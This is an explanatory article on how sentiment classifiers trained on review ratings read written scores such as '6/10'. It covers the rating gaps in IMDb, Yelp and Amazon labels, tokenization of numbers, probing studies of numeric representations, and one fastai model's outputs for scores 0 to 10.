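# How sentiment classifiers read written scores such as "6/10", and where their learned thresholds fall

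## How star ratings become training labels for sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier is a model that takes a text, most often a review of a film, restaurant or product, and outputs the probability that the writer's opinion is positive. Researchers have relied on reviews for this work since the early 2000s because reviewers grade what they review, and the grade can serve as the correct answer without anyone having to read the text. Many reviewers also repeat the grade in the review itself, in a rating string such as "6/10", "6 out of 10" or "three stars". In "6/10", the numerator (6) is the score and the scale (10) is the maximum. A classifier can learn to use a rating string like any other text.

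Most people would probably read the review "great movie, 6/10" as mildly favourable, since it praises the film and the score is just above the middle of the range. A classifier with two labels has to choose "positive" or "negative", and "positive" seems the better choice, though not with much confidence. A real classifier's output depends on the labels given to similar texts in its training data, but the best-known collection of film reviews has no labels for such a case because its makers left out every review rated 5 or 6.

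### From evidence to a label

A classifier learns from a training set of texts with their correct labels. It computes a probability for each possible label, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct label more probable. Researchers measure accuracy on a separate set of labelled texts, the test set, because a model can score well on its training set by memorising it. Most recent classifiers begin as language models that have already learned from a great deal of general text, then learn from labelled reviews in a step called fine-tuning. Only the labels define the task during fine-tuning, so the model also learns any quirks in how people made them.

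The last layer of a classifier adds up evidence in log-odds rather than probabilities. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at p = 0.5, positive above that and negative below, and they have no upper or lower limit.

In an invented example, the words "great movie" contribute +2.2, which alone would give a 0.90 probability of a positive label. Adding "6/10", which contributes −1.0, lowers the sum to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77, so the label is positive. If the score is "5/10" instead, contributing −2.0, the sum is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55, which is still barely positive. If it is "4/10", contributing −3.0, the sum is −0.8 and the probability is 0.31, so the label is negative.

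The decision threshold is the score at which the predicted label changes from negative to positive while the rest of the text stays the same, so here it is 5. Swap "great movie" for "decent movie", worth only +0.5, and keep adding one unit of log-odds per point: the threshold moves up to 7. A threshold therefore belongs to a string and its surroundings together. (In a real network the words also affect one another before the final sum, so "6/10" need not contribute the same amount in every review.)

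In this toy classifier, each extra point on the written score adds the same moderate amount. Two-way labels don't require this graded reading, since a model that gave −4 to every score of 4 or below and +4 to every score of 7 or above would fit them at least as well.

### The newsgroup reviews of 2002

Researchers have turned ratings into labels since the start of the field. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) archive of the newsgroup rec.arts.movies.reviews. They kept only reviews rated with stars or a number, because other conventions varied too widely for a program to handle. They extracted the ratings automatically, sorted them into positive, neutral and negative, and set the neutral ones aside. They limited each reviewer to fewer than 20 reviews per category so that a few prolific writers would not dominate. This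 left 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews by 144 people, from which they drew 700 of each at random. Their best classifier classified 82.9% of reviews correctly.

Before training, they also stripped the rating indicators out of the text. This was a sensible precaution. The label came from that very string, so a model that could see it would hardly have needed the rest of the review. (Pang and Lee did the same again in 2005, for a collection with finer grades.)

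The labels still needed correcting. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a blogger's reconstruction of the experiment, reprints the list of changes that came with a later version of the data. Someone named in the list only as Nathan had read reviews and moved eleven of them to the other class, sometimes against the reviewer's own rating. Several had been plainly misclassified. But all five that moved from positive to negative had three stars, which reviewers defined differently. The list quotes one reviewer's definition as "Average, hits and misses" and another's as "Pretty good, bring a friend". One review moved from negative to positive because it "reads positive", although its author had given a star and a half.

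The corrected labels are also open to dispute. One of the five three-star reviews, of Woody Allen's *Celebrity*, ends with a rating of three stars out of four. Skeptric considers its new negative label a mistake, because the reviewer liked the film well enough and found it disappointing only by Allen's standards. The reviewer calls it "a good film" but also writes "I'd almost recommend the film", followed by "Almost." Three out of four equals 7.5 out of 10, which most people would call a good score, yet a careful reader labeled five such reviews negative.

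Mark Leeper, another reviewer in the same archive, graded films from −4 to +4. Leeper's review of *Flight of the Intruder* (1990) ends with "a low 0". Zero is the midpoint of Leeper's scale, but it would be a very bad score on an ordinary ten-point scale. A program that extracted the number without the scale would badly misread the rating, and so would a classifier that had learned what "0" usually means.

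### The IMDb reviews of 2011

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset used in most later work on film reviews. The dataset has 50,000 labelled reviews from IMDb, where users rate films from 1 to 10. Reviews rated 4 or lower are labelled negative and those rated 7 or higher are labelled positive, with half the reviews in each class. The labelled set has no reviews rated 5 or 6, and these two missing ratings form the label gap.

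Maas and colleagues explain the gap by saying that they followed earlier work in considering only "highly polarized" reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page similarly calls the reviews "highly polar". Both phrases overstate how polarized a 4 or a 7 is. A viewer who gives a film 7 out of 10 often has complaints about it, but under these labels that review counts as much as a 10.

According to the README file in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models online, 25,000 reviews are for training and 25,000 for testing. No film has more than 30 reviews, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings, and no film appears in both halves. Memorizing that a certain title or actor went with bad reviews therefore doesn't improve a model's test score. Another 50,000 unlabeled reviews do include some rated 5 or 6, but their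 ratings are withheld.

The name of each labelled file includes the original rating, so 200_8.txt is review 200, rated 8. Neither the paper nor the README gives the number of reviews at each rating, but anyone can count them from the file names. Classifiers are ordinarily trained on only the review text and one of two labels, so reviews rated 1 and 4 have the same label.

The paper that set this two-way standard also used graded labels. When Maas and colleagues trained their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), they mapped the ten ratings linearly onto the interval from 0 to 1 and treated the result as a probability of positive sentiment. If 1 maps to 0 and 10 to 1, a rating of 4 becomes 0.33 and a rating of 7 becomes 0.67. Only the benchmark task, which nearly everyone adopted afterwards, reduced the ratings to 0 and 1.

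Unlike in 2002, the rating strings are also still in the text. Among the first reviews in Hugging Face's copy, one viewer writes "2 out of 10" about a zombie film, and another was "REALLY kind giving it a 4 out of 10". Both reviews are labeled negative, as you would expect from their scores.

The best available estimate of how many reviews contain such a string is indirect. For *The Rating Game*, Borgholt, Simonsen and Hovy (2015) collected 2,000 other IMDb reviews and removed those that mentioned their own rating, so that people could guess the ratings from the prose alone. They also set aside a tenth of the initial data as test questions for their annotators, which left 1,629 reviews. If the two groups did not overlap, about 170 reviews, or 9%, had stated their rating. The sample included only reviews of 800 to 2,000 characters, so the figure may not carry over exactly to the larger dataset.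 If it did, a little over 2,000 of that dataset's 25,000 training reviews would contain a rating string, which is a small minority but enough for a model to learn from.

### What fills the label gap

The gap is only in the ratings, so the digits 5 and 6 can still appear anywhere in the text. The same few screens of negative reviews on Hugging Face include a viewer who regrets spending $5 on a film, one who bought a film for $5.50 at Walmart, and one who thinks "a 5 year old could act better". Another review opens with the date its author watched the film, 8/3/2003, in which "8/3" has the same form as a rating.

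A review can also contain a score of 5 or 6 that isn't the reviewer's star rating for the film. "5/5" is full marks on a shorter scale. A reviewer may give the photography 6 and the film 8, quote the site's average, or mention the score of an earlier film in the series. The site accepts only whole numbers, so someone who wants to award 6.5 has to choose 6 or 7 there but can still write 6.5 in the text. These are all ordinary things to write, though it is hard to say how common each is in the IMDb data.

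A model trained on these labels has some associations with the digit 6 and with "/10", and much stronger ones with the scores on either side of 6/10. But its training data did not include a body of labeled reviews whose overall verdict was "6/10". Its output for "great movie, 6/10" is therefore an extrapolation, and the location of this gap in the labeled scores affects where the threshold falls.

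### Yelp, Amazon and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Much larger collections followed, with the cut in nearly the same place. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built two-way "polarity" sets from Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses and from Amazon product reviews, both rated from one to five stars. The rule for Amazon is clear from an earlier version of the work, *Text Understanding from Scratch*, in which Zhang and LeCun (2015) counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive. They dropped three-star reviews because some of them "are not obviously negative or positive", and pointed to studies in which human raters agreed on the polarity of random text only about 60% to 80% of the time. They decided against a third, neutral class because keeping the classes equal in size would have meant making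 them smaller.

In their table of 34.7 million Amazon reviews, 20.7 million have five stars and only 2.9 million have three. The polarity set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews but still favours extreme ratings. Of its two million positive reviews, 1,275,000 have five stars and 725,000 have four. The negative reviews split the same way, with more one-star than two-star ratings.

The published rule for Yelp is wrong. The 2015 paper gives stars 1 and 2 as negative and "3 and 4" as positive, which leaves out five-star reviews. A Hugging Face user, Davidg707, checked this in *Fix definition of positive/negative* by matching texts from the two-way test set with the same texts in the five-star version. Every match with a negative label had one or two stars, and every match with a positive label had four or five. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentiment Classification on Business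 Reviews* (2017) nevertheless describes the set as having no five-star reviews, and a survey, *Deep Learning-based Sentiment Classification* (2023), repeats the "3 and 4". Three-star reviews actually fall in the gap between Yelp's two labels, so these descriptions would wrongly lead a reader to expect a Yelp model to classify "3/5" as firmly positive.

The task is far easier without the middle ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on both versions. With synonym replacement to vary the training texts, their large network had an error rate of 4.9% on two-way Amazon labels and 40.5% on the five-star labels. On Yelp the figures were 5.8% and 39.3%. The rates are not directly comparable, because guessing among five options is harder than guessing between two. They do suggest that prose seldom indicates the exact star rating, so a written score is especially useful to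 a model when one is present.

The labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank come from people who read and judged the text, not from reviewers' ratings. The dataset contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews (*Emotions are Subtle*, 2021) and the phrases within them. The five-way version runs from very negative to very positive, and the two-way version drops the neutral class. Some examples are only a few words long. In Hugging Face's copy of the two-way data, "a smile on your face" is labelled positive, and so, less obviously, is "in world cinema". In Hugging Face's *sst5 bert*, a sentence that asks for "a little more human being" and "a little less product" is labelled neutral, although it sounds like a complaint.

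| Dataset | Basis of the label | Negative | Left out | Positive | Labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup reviews (2002) | Reviewer's stars or number, various scales | Low | Neutral | High | 1,400 |
| IMDb (2011) | Reviewer's rating, 1–10 | 1–4 | 5, 6 | 7–10 | 50,000 |
| Yelp polarity (2015) | Reviewer's stars, 1–5 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4, 5 | 598,000 |
| Amazon polarity (2015) | Reviewer's stars, 1–5 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4, 5 | 4,000,000 |
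| Treebank, two-way | Annotators' judgement of a phrase | Negative, very negative | Neutral | Positive, very positive | About 67,000 for training |

The three large review sets have matching cut points where their scales can be compared. Two stars out of five, or 4 out of 10, is negative in all three, and three stars, or 6 out of 10, is missing from all three. A 7 out of 10 has no exact equivalent in whole stars. The Treebank does not belong on this scale because its labels do not come from reviewers' own ratings, so a model trained only on its phrases has no such link between a digit in the text and the label.

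### When the stars and the prose disagree

All the review sets rest on the assumption that a reviewer's rating matches what the reviewer wrote. When it doesn't, the label misdescribes the text, an error known as label noise. Two groups of researchers, nine years apart, estimated that the rating and the text disagree in about one review in five.

For *Fault in your stars* (2017), Aralikatte, Gantayat and colleagues had three annotators read 8,600 reviews of ten popular Android apps and assign stars without seeing the original ratings. They counted a mismatch only when the two ratings fell in different categories: bad (one or two stars), neutral (three) or good (four or five). About 20% of the reviews were mismatched. One that said "Crashing all the time" came with five stars, while a user who called Instagram "the best in the world" gave it one. Outdated ratings may explain some of the mismatches,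 since 65% of the app users they surveyed said they never update the rating when they update the review.

More recently, Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026, *Fault of Our Stars*) studied 16,156 English reviews of tourist attractions in Sri Lanka, written between 2010 and 2023. They grouped the stars into the same three classes and used a ready-made sentiment model to classify the text. The star class and the model's label disagreed in 18.6% of reviews. The most common mismatch was positive text with three stars (38.4% of mismatches), followed by neutral text with four or five stars (28.3%). Museums had the highest mismatch rate (26.3%) and national parks the lowest (12.8%).

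The 18.6% figure is somewhat doubtful because the model that classified the text was trained on Twitter posts and agreed with human labels on 83% of 300 reviews. A model with that error rate would produce roughly 17% disagreement even if every reviewer's stars matched their text. Abaiyan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mismatches may be model errors and that nobody checked them by hand. The app study is better evidence for "one in five", although app reviews are short and its annotators followed a strict rule that allowed five stars only for praise without a complaint or request.

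One in five is too high a mismatch rate for a two-class dataset. Most of the mismatches in both studies involve the neutral class, either as the rating or as the sentiment of the text, and two-class datasets usually leave out every review with a middle rating. The remaining outright contradictions are reviews with negative text and a high rating, or the reverse. In Aralikatte and colleagues' table, there are 487 of these, or 6.4% of the reviews not rated three stars. In the tourism data, they make up about 2% of all reviews.

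The IMDb evidence points to the same range. Borgholt and colleagues asked people to infer a film reviewer's rating from text that did not mention it. The mean of several readers' estimates differed from the true rating by an average of 0.96 points on the ten-point scale, and by more than two points in slightly over 5% of cases. An estimate has to be off by at least three points to cross the IMDb label gap, from 4 to 7 or back. So perhaps 5% of such labels, and probably fewer, contradict what a group of careful readers would infer from the text.

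The same studies give some support for dropping three-star reviews. Of the 1,015 app reviews with three stars, the annotators read 495 as bad, 397 as neutral and 123 as good. But among three-star tourism reviews whose text was not classed as neutral, positive texts outnumber negative ones by more than two to one. If three stars lean negative in app reviews and positive in tourism reviews, no single label would suit them, and the same is probably true of "6/10".

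Label noise of this kind affects a review's prose more than any rating string in it. Where the prose contradicts the rating, it predicts the label wrongly, but a rating string in the same review will usually predict it correctly because it repeats the rating that the label came from. On the rough figures above, the IMDb training set would hold something like a hundred reviews with both a rating string and contradictory prose. In nearly all of them the string would match the label, and each of these reviews pushes the model slightly further towards relying on the number over the words.

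## How a text model represents the digits in "6/10"

Before a neural network processes a review, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, digits, punctuation marks or word fragments, and looks each one up in a fixed list called the vocabulary. For every entry, the model stores an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that training adjusts. The network works on these embeddings instead of the characters, so anything that makes "6" more like "7" than like "banana" has to come from the embeddings or from the layers above them.

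### Where tokenizers cut the string

The word-level tokenizer in spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, cuts a word at a slash only if a letter follows, so it splits "and/or" but keeps "6/10" whole. The rule appears in Hugging Face's *spacy tokenizer*, a lightly edited copy of spaCy's settings. In a vocabulary built with this rule, "6/10" and "7/10" are separate entries, and a model has to learn what each one means from examples that contain it.

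fastai, a library for training neural networks whose documentation uses IMDb reviews as an example, runs its own rules before spaCy's. According to *NLP Preprocessing*, the documentation for fastai's first version, one of the default rules adds spaces around certain characters. *Text core*, which documents the current version, names them as "/" and "#". With the spaces in place, spaCy returns "6", "/" and "10" as three tokens, and every score out of ten shares the last two.

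Other fastai rules handle unusual scores less well. The library replaces tokens that are too rare in the training texts with a marker for unknown words, so "6.85/10" could become "unknown / 10". Another rule shortens runs of a repeated character, so "10000/10" becomes a 1, a repetition marker, the count 4 and a 0, followed by the slash and the 10.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and a common starting point for sentiment classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces. Its tokenizer makes each punctuation mark a separate token, and then a procedure called WordPiece breaks any word missing from the vocabulary into smaller known pieces. "6/10" becomes three tokens ("6", "/" and "10"), while "7.5/10" becomes five ("7", ".", "5", "/" and "10"). The "5" after the decimal point starts out with the same embedding as the "5" in "5/10".

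Current language models mostly use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent neighbouring pieces of text. A fixed pattern usually limits the merging, and models differ in how many digits it allows in one piece. According to Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the Qwen2 models use the same pattern as OpenAI's cl100k, except that Qwen2 takes one digit at a time and cl100k takes up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest open models and the newer Llama models in the three-digit group, and Google's PaLM and the early Llama models in the single-digit group. *Benford's Curse* (2025) adds Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 to the single-digit group. For Claude, Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, inferred groups of three from the token counts that Anthropic's service returns.

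| Text | fastai with spaCy | BERT | cl100k (OpenAI) | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/10 | 6 · / · 10 | 6 · / · 10 | 6 · / · 10 | 6 · / · 1 · 0 |
| 6 out of 10 | 6 · out · of · 10 | 6 · out · of · 10 | 6 · out · of · (space) · 10 | 6 · out · of · (space) · 1 · 0 |
| six out of ten | six · out · of · ten | six · out · of · ten | six · out · of · ten | six · out · of · ten |
| 7.5/10 | 7.5 · / · 10 | 7 · . · 5 · / · 10 | 7 · . · 5 · / · 10 | 7 · . · 5 · / · 1 · 0 |
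| 10/10 | 10 · / · 10 | 10 · / · 10 | 10 · / · 10 | 1 · 0 · / · 1 · 0 |

When each digit is a separate token, the worst and best scores on the scale, "1/10" and "10/10", begin with the same token. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), which is about models choosing among numbered options, notes that options 1 and 10 share their first token under such a tokenizer. A model that processes text from left to right can't tell the two scores apart until the next token. A large model can easily learn to distinguish them, but the score isn't in any single embedding.

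"Six out of ten" shares no number token with "6 out of 10", so a model has to learn from training that the two mean the same. A language model trained on general text has many chances to learn this, but a classifier trained from scratch on reviews would have to learn it from reviews that spell out the score.

### The arithmetic of a rating

Suppose a review contains a score of n on a scale of m. A graded reading would divide one by the other and compare the result with some reference point c, so that the score contributes

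k × (n/m − c)

to the log-odds, where k sets how strongly the model reacts. The invented classifier in the previous section, in which "4/10", "5/10" and "6/10" contributed −3, −2 and −1, follows this formula with k = 10 and c = 0.7. Extended to other scales, it would give "3/5" the same −1 as "6/10", and "5/5" a contribution of +3.

To interpret a score such as "6/10", a model needs to represent the order of the numbers, so that 6 falls between 5 and 7. It also needs to represent their magnitude, because order alone doesn't determine whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 1 to 6. Finally, it needs to combine the number with the scale, which comes several tokens later in "6 out of 10" and is missing from "I'd give it a 6".

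A much simpler rule uses only the numerator, n, and contributes n − 7. It matches the formula for scores out of ten but fails on other scales. A "5/5" contributes −2 and a "4/4" contributes −3, when both should contribute +3. But IMDb users rate films out of ten, so most ratings in their reviews probably are too, and a model trained on those reviews would rarely be penalized for the error. At least one film-review model does give similar outputs for "x out of 5" and "x out of 10".

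Division is awkward for a network whose basic operations are multiplying by fixed weights and adding. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, since ln(n/m) = ln n − ln m. A model that represented the logarithm of each number along some direction in its embeddings would only need to subtract, and "4/5" and "8/10" would get the same value. But the steps between scores would be uneven, with the logarithm rising by 0.69 from 1/10 to 2/10, by 0.18 from 5/10 to 6/10, and by only 0.11 from 9/10 to 10/10.

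A model could also memorize a separate value for each pair instead of doing arithmetic. Scales of four, five and ten have only 19 whole-number scores between them (leaving out zero), so a network could easily store them all. This would handle "5/5" correctly if enough training reviews contained it, but the label gap leaves the value for "6/10" almost unconstrained. If the embedding of 6 lies between those of 5 and 7, the model can use what it learned about those digits. Otherwise, its output for "6/10" is close to arbitrary.

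### What the 2019 probes found

Researchers usually test whether embeddings encode order or magnitude by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property of a token from its embedding. The embeddings stay fixed during training. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes on three tasks: picking the largest of five numbers of similar size, recovering a number's value, and adding two numbers. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the whole numbers in a range and tested it on the rest.

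A probe on BERT's embeddings picked the largest of five numbers from 0 to 99 with 95% accuracy. GloVe, an older set of embeddings with one entry per word, reached 90%, and ELMo, which builds its embeddings from characters, reached 98%. Random embeddings gave 16%, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy fell as the range grew, to 52% for numbers up to 9,999, compared with 76% for ELMo. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the cause was BERT's use of word pieces, because two numbers of similar value can be split into very different pieces. BERT also did worse on decimals, with 82% for numbers up to 99.9, while ELMo reached 91%. In half of those lists, the numbers differed only after the decimal point, as "7.5" and "7.8" do.

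These results look encouraging for "6/10" because ratings are small numbers, but the value-recovery results are less encouraging. For numbers from 0 to 99, the probe on BERT's embeddings had a typical error (root mean square) of 3.2, which is enough to cross the IMDb label gap. A probe trained only on the numbers 0 to 10 might do better, though it would have very few examples to learn from.

A second reason for caution is that an untrained character-level network, with random weights, scored 97% on the same pick-the-largest task. The network passed along the digits from its input in scrambled form, and the probe learned to recover their order. So a high score shows that a probe can learn to extract the order of numbers from a representation, but not that the model had already learned that order.

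These results are for numbers within the range the probe had trained on, and performance was much worse outside it. Probes trained to recover values from −500 to 500 failed on numbers up to 2,000. With BERT's embeddings, the predictions stayed near the highest training value, while with word2vec, another set of word embeddings, they fell as the true number rose. Probes trained to pick the largest number from lists of numbers between 0 and 150 were right 35% of the time with BERT when the numbers were between 151 and 160, and 14% when they were between 151 and 200.

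The same thing happened in a complete model. NAQANet, which answers questions about passages containing numbers, scored 67.7 on questions asking for the largest or smallest item. Its score fell to 32.0 when Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random factor between 11 and 100, although this did not change which item was the correct answer.

By this numerical standard, the label gap is easier to handle than "0/10", "11/10" or "100/10", because 5 and 6 lie between labeled scores and the others fall outside that range. However, a classifier gets less information from a rating string than the probes had. The probes learned from exact values, while a classifier learns only that 4 is negative and 7 is positive, and many curves fit those two points.

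### Numbers inside a whole sentence

A classifier has to find the number among the other words in a sentence, and the evidence that models can do this is less encouraging. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence or passage into a single embedding for use in search and classification. Their dataset has 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", one answer gives a ratio of 220 and the other 180. A model passes if its embedding of the question is closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one.

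Average accuracy over all formats was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and BERT-type models 51%. Single digits were somewhat easier than longer numbers. On single digits, the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 62.5%, and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, 50.2%. On numbers with one decimal place, such as 8.3, the 13 models averaged 51.5%. Spelling the numbers out helped most models slightly. The models also did markedly better on questions about "above" than on questions about "below", which suggests that part of what looks like comparison is a preference for the larger number.

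Deng and colleagues then measured how much changing a number changes a sentence's embedding. They wrote 1,000 sentences about a shareholder, identical except for the size of the holding, and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare the embeddings of sentences with neighbouring values. The similarities were close to the maximum of one, much higher than for the bare numbers. Rewording the test questions to remove the financial context generally raised accuracy. A score in a 200-word review has far more text around it than the numbers in these tests did.

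Still, this test can miss numerical information that the embeddings contain. It measures similarity across all dimensions, so a number encoded in only a few of them may barely affect the result. Fine-tuning can give those dimensions more weight if they help predict the label. The near-chance results here mean that general-purpose embeddings do not represent numbers prominently, but a fine-tuned sentiment classifier may well be different.

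The study also reports a probing result, but it is unreliable. Numerical values seemed easier to recover from the BERT-type models, even though those models did worse on the questions, and Deng and colleagues concluded that probes are a poor guide to performance. But their measure of fit, adjusted R², is above 1 for every model, which should be impossible. The formula breaks down when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test items, and a worse fit then gives a higher score.

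### Logarithms, circles and the step from 9 to 10

Since 2024, researchers have found more structure in language models' representations of numbers than early probes detected, and some of this work applies directly to scores from 0 to 10. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that earlier work underestimated the accuracy of number embeddings because it used the wrong kind of probe.

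*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that models place numbers roughly on a logarithmic scale, which would turn division into subtraction. It tested several possible explanations for the distances between numbers inside models. Differences in the logarithm accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in those distances, and differences in the number of digits for 8% to 15%. The paper also cites 2025 work by Zhu and colleagues, whose probes fitted ordinary values better than logarithms, and argues that the two results are compatible.

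Studies have also found that models represent digits as positions on a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model sums of three-digit numbers and found that, in its deeper layers, the states just before the answer were grouped by digit in a rough circle. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* attributes a more general version to Levy and Geva (2025), in which each digit of a longer number has its own circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different models arrive at similar repeating patterns. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, a simple probe recovered the last digit of a number almost perfectly (99.9% on a scale where 0 is chance). The same kind of probe did no better than chance at finding the remainder after division by 7, so the embeddings reflect the decimal system more than arithmetic in general.

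A circle represents ratings poorly because it puts 9 next to 0, and a model with only the last digit could not distinguish "10/10" from "0/10". Models evidently carry information about size as well, so this need not cause errors, but a classifier has to use the right part of the representation. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found a related tension in models' similarity judgements between treating numbers as quantities and treating them as strings of characters, by which 10 is closer to 1 than to 9.

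The step from 9 to 10 also shows up in the distances between a model's internal representations of numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured these distances for the numbers 4 to 20 in six open models, placing each number in ordinary sentences. In every model, and at every layer of the main analysis, a logarithmic scale with an extra jump between 9 and 10 fitted the distances better than a smooth one. The improvement was small. For one Llama 3 model, the best correlation with the measured distances rose from 0.921 to 0.940. There was no such jump at 15.

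Tokenization alone does not explain the jump between 9 and 10, because Llama 3 shows it despite having a single token for each number. If a sentiment classifier inherited this geometry, "10/10" would be slightly further from "9/10" than expected from the numerical difference. That might suit film reviews, where full marks often have a special meaning, but Cacioli did not test ratings.

### Information present and information used

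Every result so far concerns what someone can recover from a representation. Showing that the model's output depends on that information requires separate evidence. A classifier could represent the scores in perfect order in its middle layers and still base its decision on whether the token is "7", "8", "9" or "10".

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared what models' internal states encode about numbers with what the models answer. They asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. In seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes on the internal states picked the larger number 93% to 99% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time. Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, regardless of the values, though a probe on its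 internal states was right 96% of the time.

Language models can compare numbers. The same models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, scored 94% on the mixed pairs. Fine-tuning on the task also raised the seven open models' average from 57% to 92%. Training on labelled examples can therefore teach a model to use numerical information it previously ignored, or at least to answer as if it did. Which information it learns to use depends on the training task. Yuchi and colleagues rewarded correct comparisons, whereas two-way sentiment labels don't require a graded reading.

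Their paper lists as a limitation that "Probing reveals representation, not usage." To establish use, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. The best-known example for numbers is the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the smallest GPT-2 model unfinished sentences about events with a known start year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and looked at the two digits it predicted next. In this example, any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. On average, the model gave end years later than the start year 81.7 percentage points more probability than the others.

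They then replaced the input to one component at a time with the input from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. If the predictions got worse, that component mattered. The components that mattered formed a small circuit. In it, several attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where four later layers process it. The last three of these layers raise the probability of larger numbers. Each uses many neurons that do only a fraction of the comparison. The margin was still 72.7 points when the real start year reached only this circuit, and fell to −36.6 when it reached everything except the circuit.

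Hanna and colleagues also found that the start years lay in order along a curve inside the circuit, which is the kind of structure a probing study looks for. But when they removed the dimensions that held this ordering, performance hardly changed. When they erased all information about the year that a linear probe could extract from the attention heads' output, the margin dropped only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Some information may have survived in a form that linear methods miss, but most of the model's performance did not depend on the ordering.

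The circuit is not a general comparison device. It also activated on sentences that gave the end year and asked for the start year, and the model still predicted larger numbers when the answer should have been smaller. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for the last two digits of a year, the model repeated YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and real mathematics.

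A rating requires a different comparison, between a ratio and a fixed reference point, which none of these experiments traced through a sentiment classifier. They do suggest ways to test how a classifier reads a score. If changing "6/10" to "8/10" in an otherwise identical review changes the output, the classifier uses the numerator, but it may have either memorized a list of scores or learned their magnitude. Changing "5/5" to "5/10" tests whether it uses the denominator. Comparing "37/50" with "13/50" tests for magnitude, because reviewers rarely write either score and a memorized list would help little.

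## What one movie-review model does with every score from 0 to 10

On 30 August 2020, a blogger taking an online deep learning course entered "0 out of 10" into a movie-review classifier as a complete review, then did the same with each whole-number score up to "10 out of 10". The blogger's post, *FastAI Course, Part II, Lesson 1 and sentiment analysis*, lists the probability of a positive label for each score. The blogger was new to language processing and was only playing with the model, but the list includes the scores in the label gap. A second list repeats the lower scores on a five-point scale.

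### The model and its training data

The post names the model's architecture, AWD-LSTM, but not its training data. AWD-LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary of the text. The course was fastai's, and fastai's own material describes the training. O'Reilly's *Your Deep Learning Journey*, the first chapter of the course book, trains the lesson's classifier on the IMDb review dataset from Maas and colleagues and reports 93.1% accuracy. *Text transfer learning*, a page of the library's documentation, has the same code and adds that the network was first trained to predict the next word on Wikipedia.

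So the model's training data had no reviews rated 5 or 6. *lesson4 imdb.ipynb*, a notebook from an earlier version of the course, also notes this label gap.

### Eleven scores in log-odds

The table shows the blogger's probabilities for both scales, with each one converted to log-odds.

| Score (x) | "x out of 10" | Log-odds | "x out of 5" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5402 | +0.16 | 0.5570 | +0.23 |
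| 1 | 0.4478 | −0.21 | 0.4760 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2972 | −0.86 | 0.3281 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 0.3741 | −0.51 | 0.4038 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.3798 | −0.49 | 0.4073 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.8475 | +1.72 | 0.8569 | +1.79 |
| 6 | 0.9897 | +4.57 | | |
| 7 | 0.99996 | +10.13 | | |
| 8 | 0.99991 | +9.32 | | |
| 9 | 0.9998 | +8.52 | | |
| 10 | 0.99996 | +10.13 | | |

On the ten-point scale, the label changes from negative to positive between 4 and 5, so the decision threshold for a bare score is 5. Measured by probability alone, nearly all of the change also occurs near that threshold. The probability of a positive label rises by 0.47 from 4 to 5, by 0.14 from 5 to 6, and by only 0.01 from 6 to 7.

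The order is reversed in log-odds. The same three steps add 2.2, 2.9 and 5.6, so the largest is the step to 7, the lowest rating with a positive label in the training data. This step looks small in probability because the probability is already close to 1. It rises only from 0.9897 to 0.99996, but that cuts the probability of a negative label from about 1 in 97 to 1 in 25,000.

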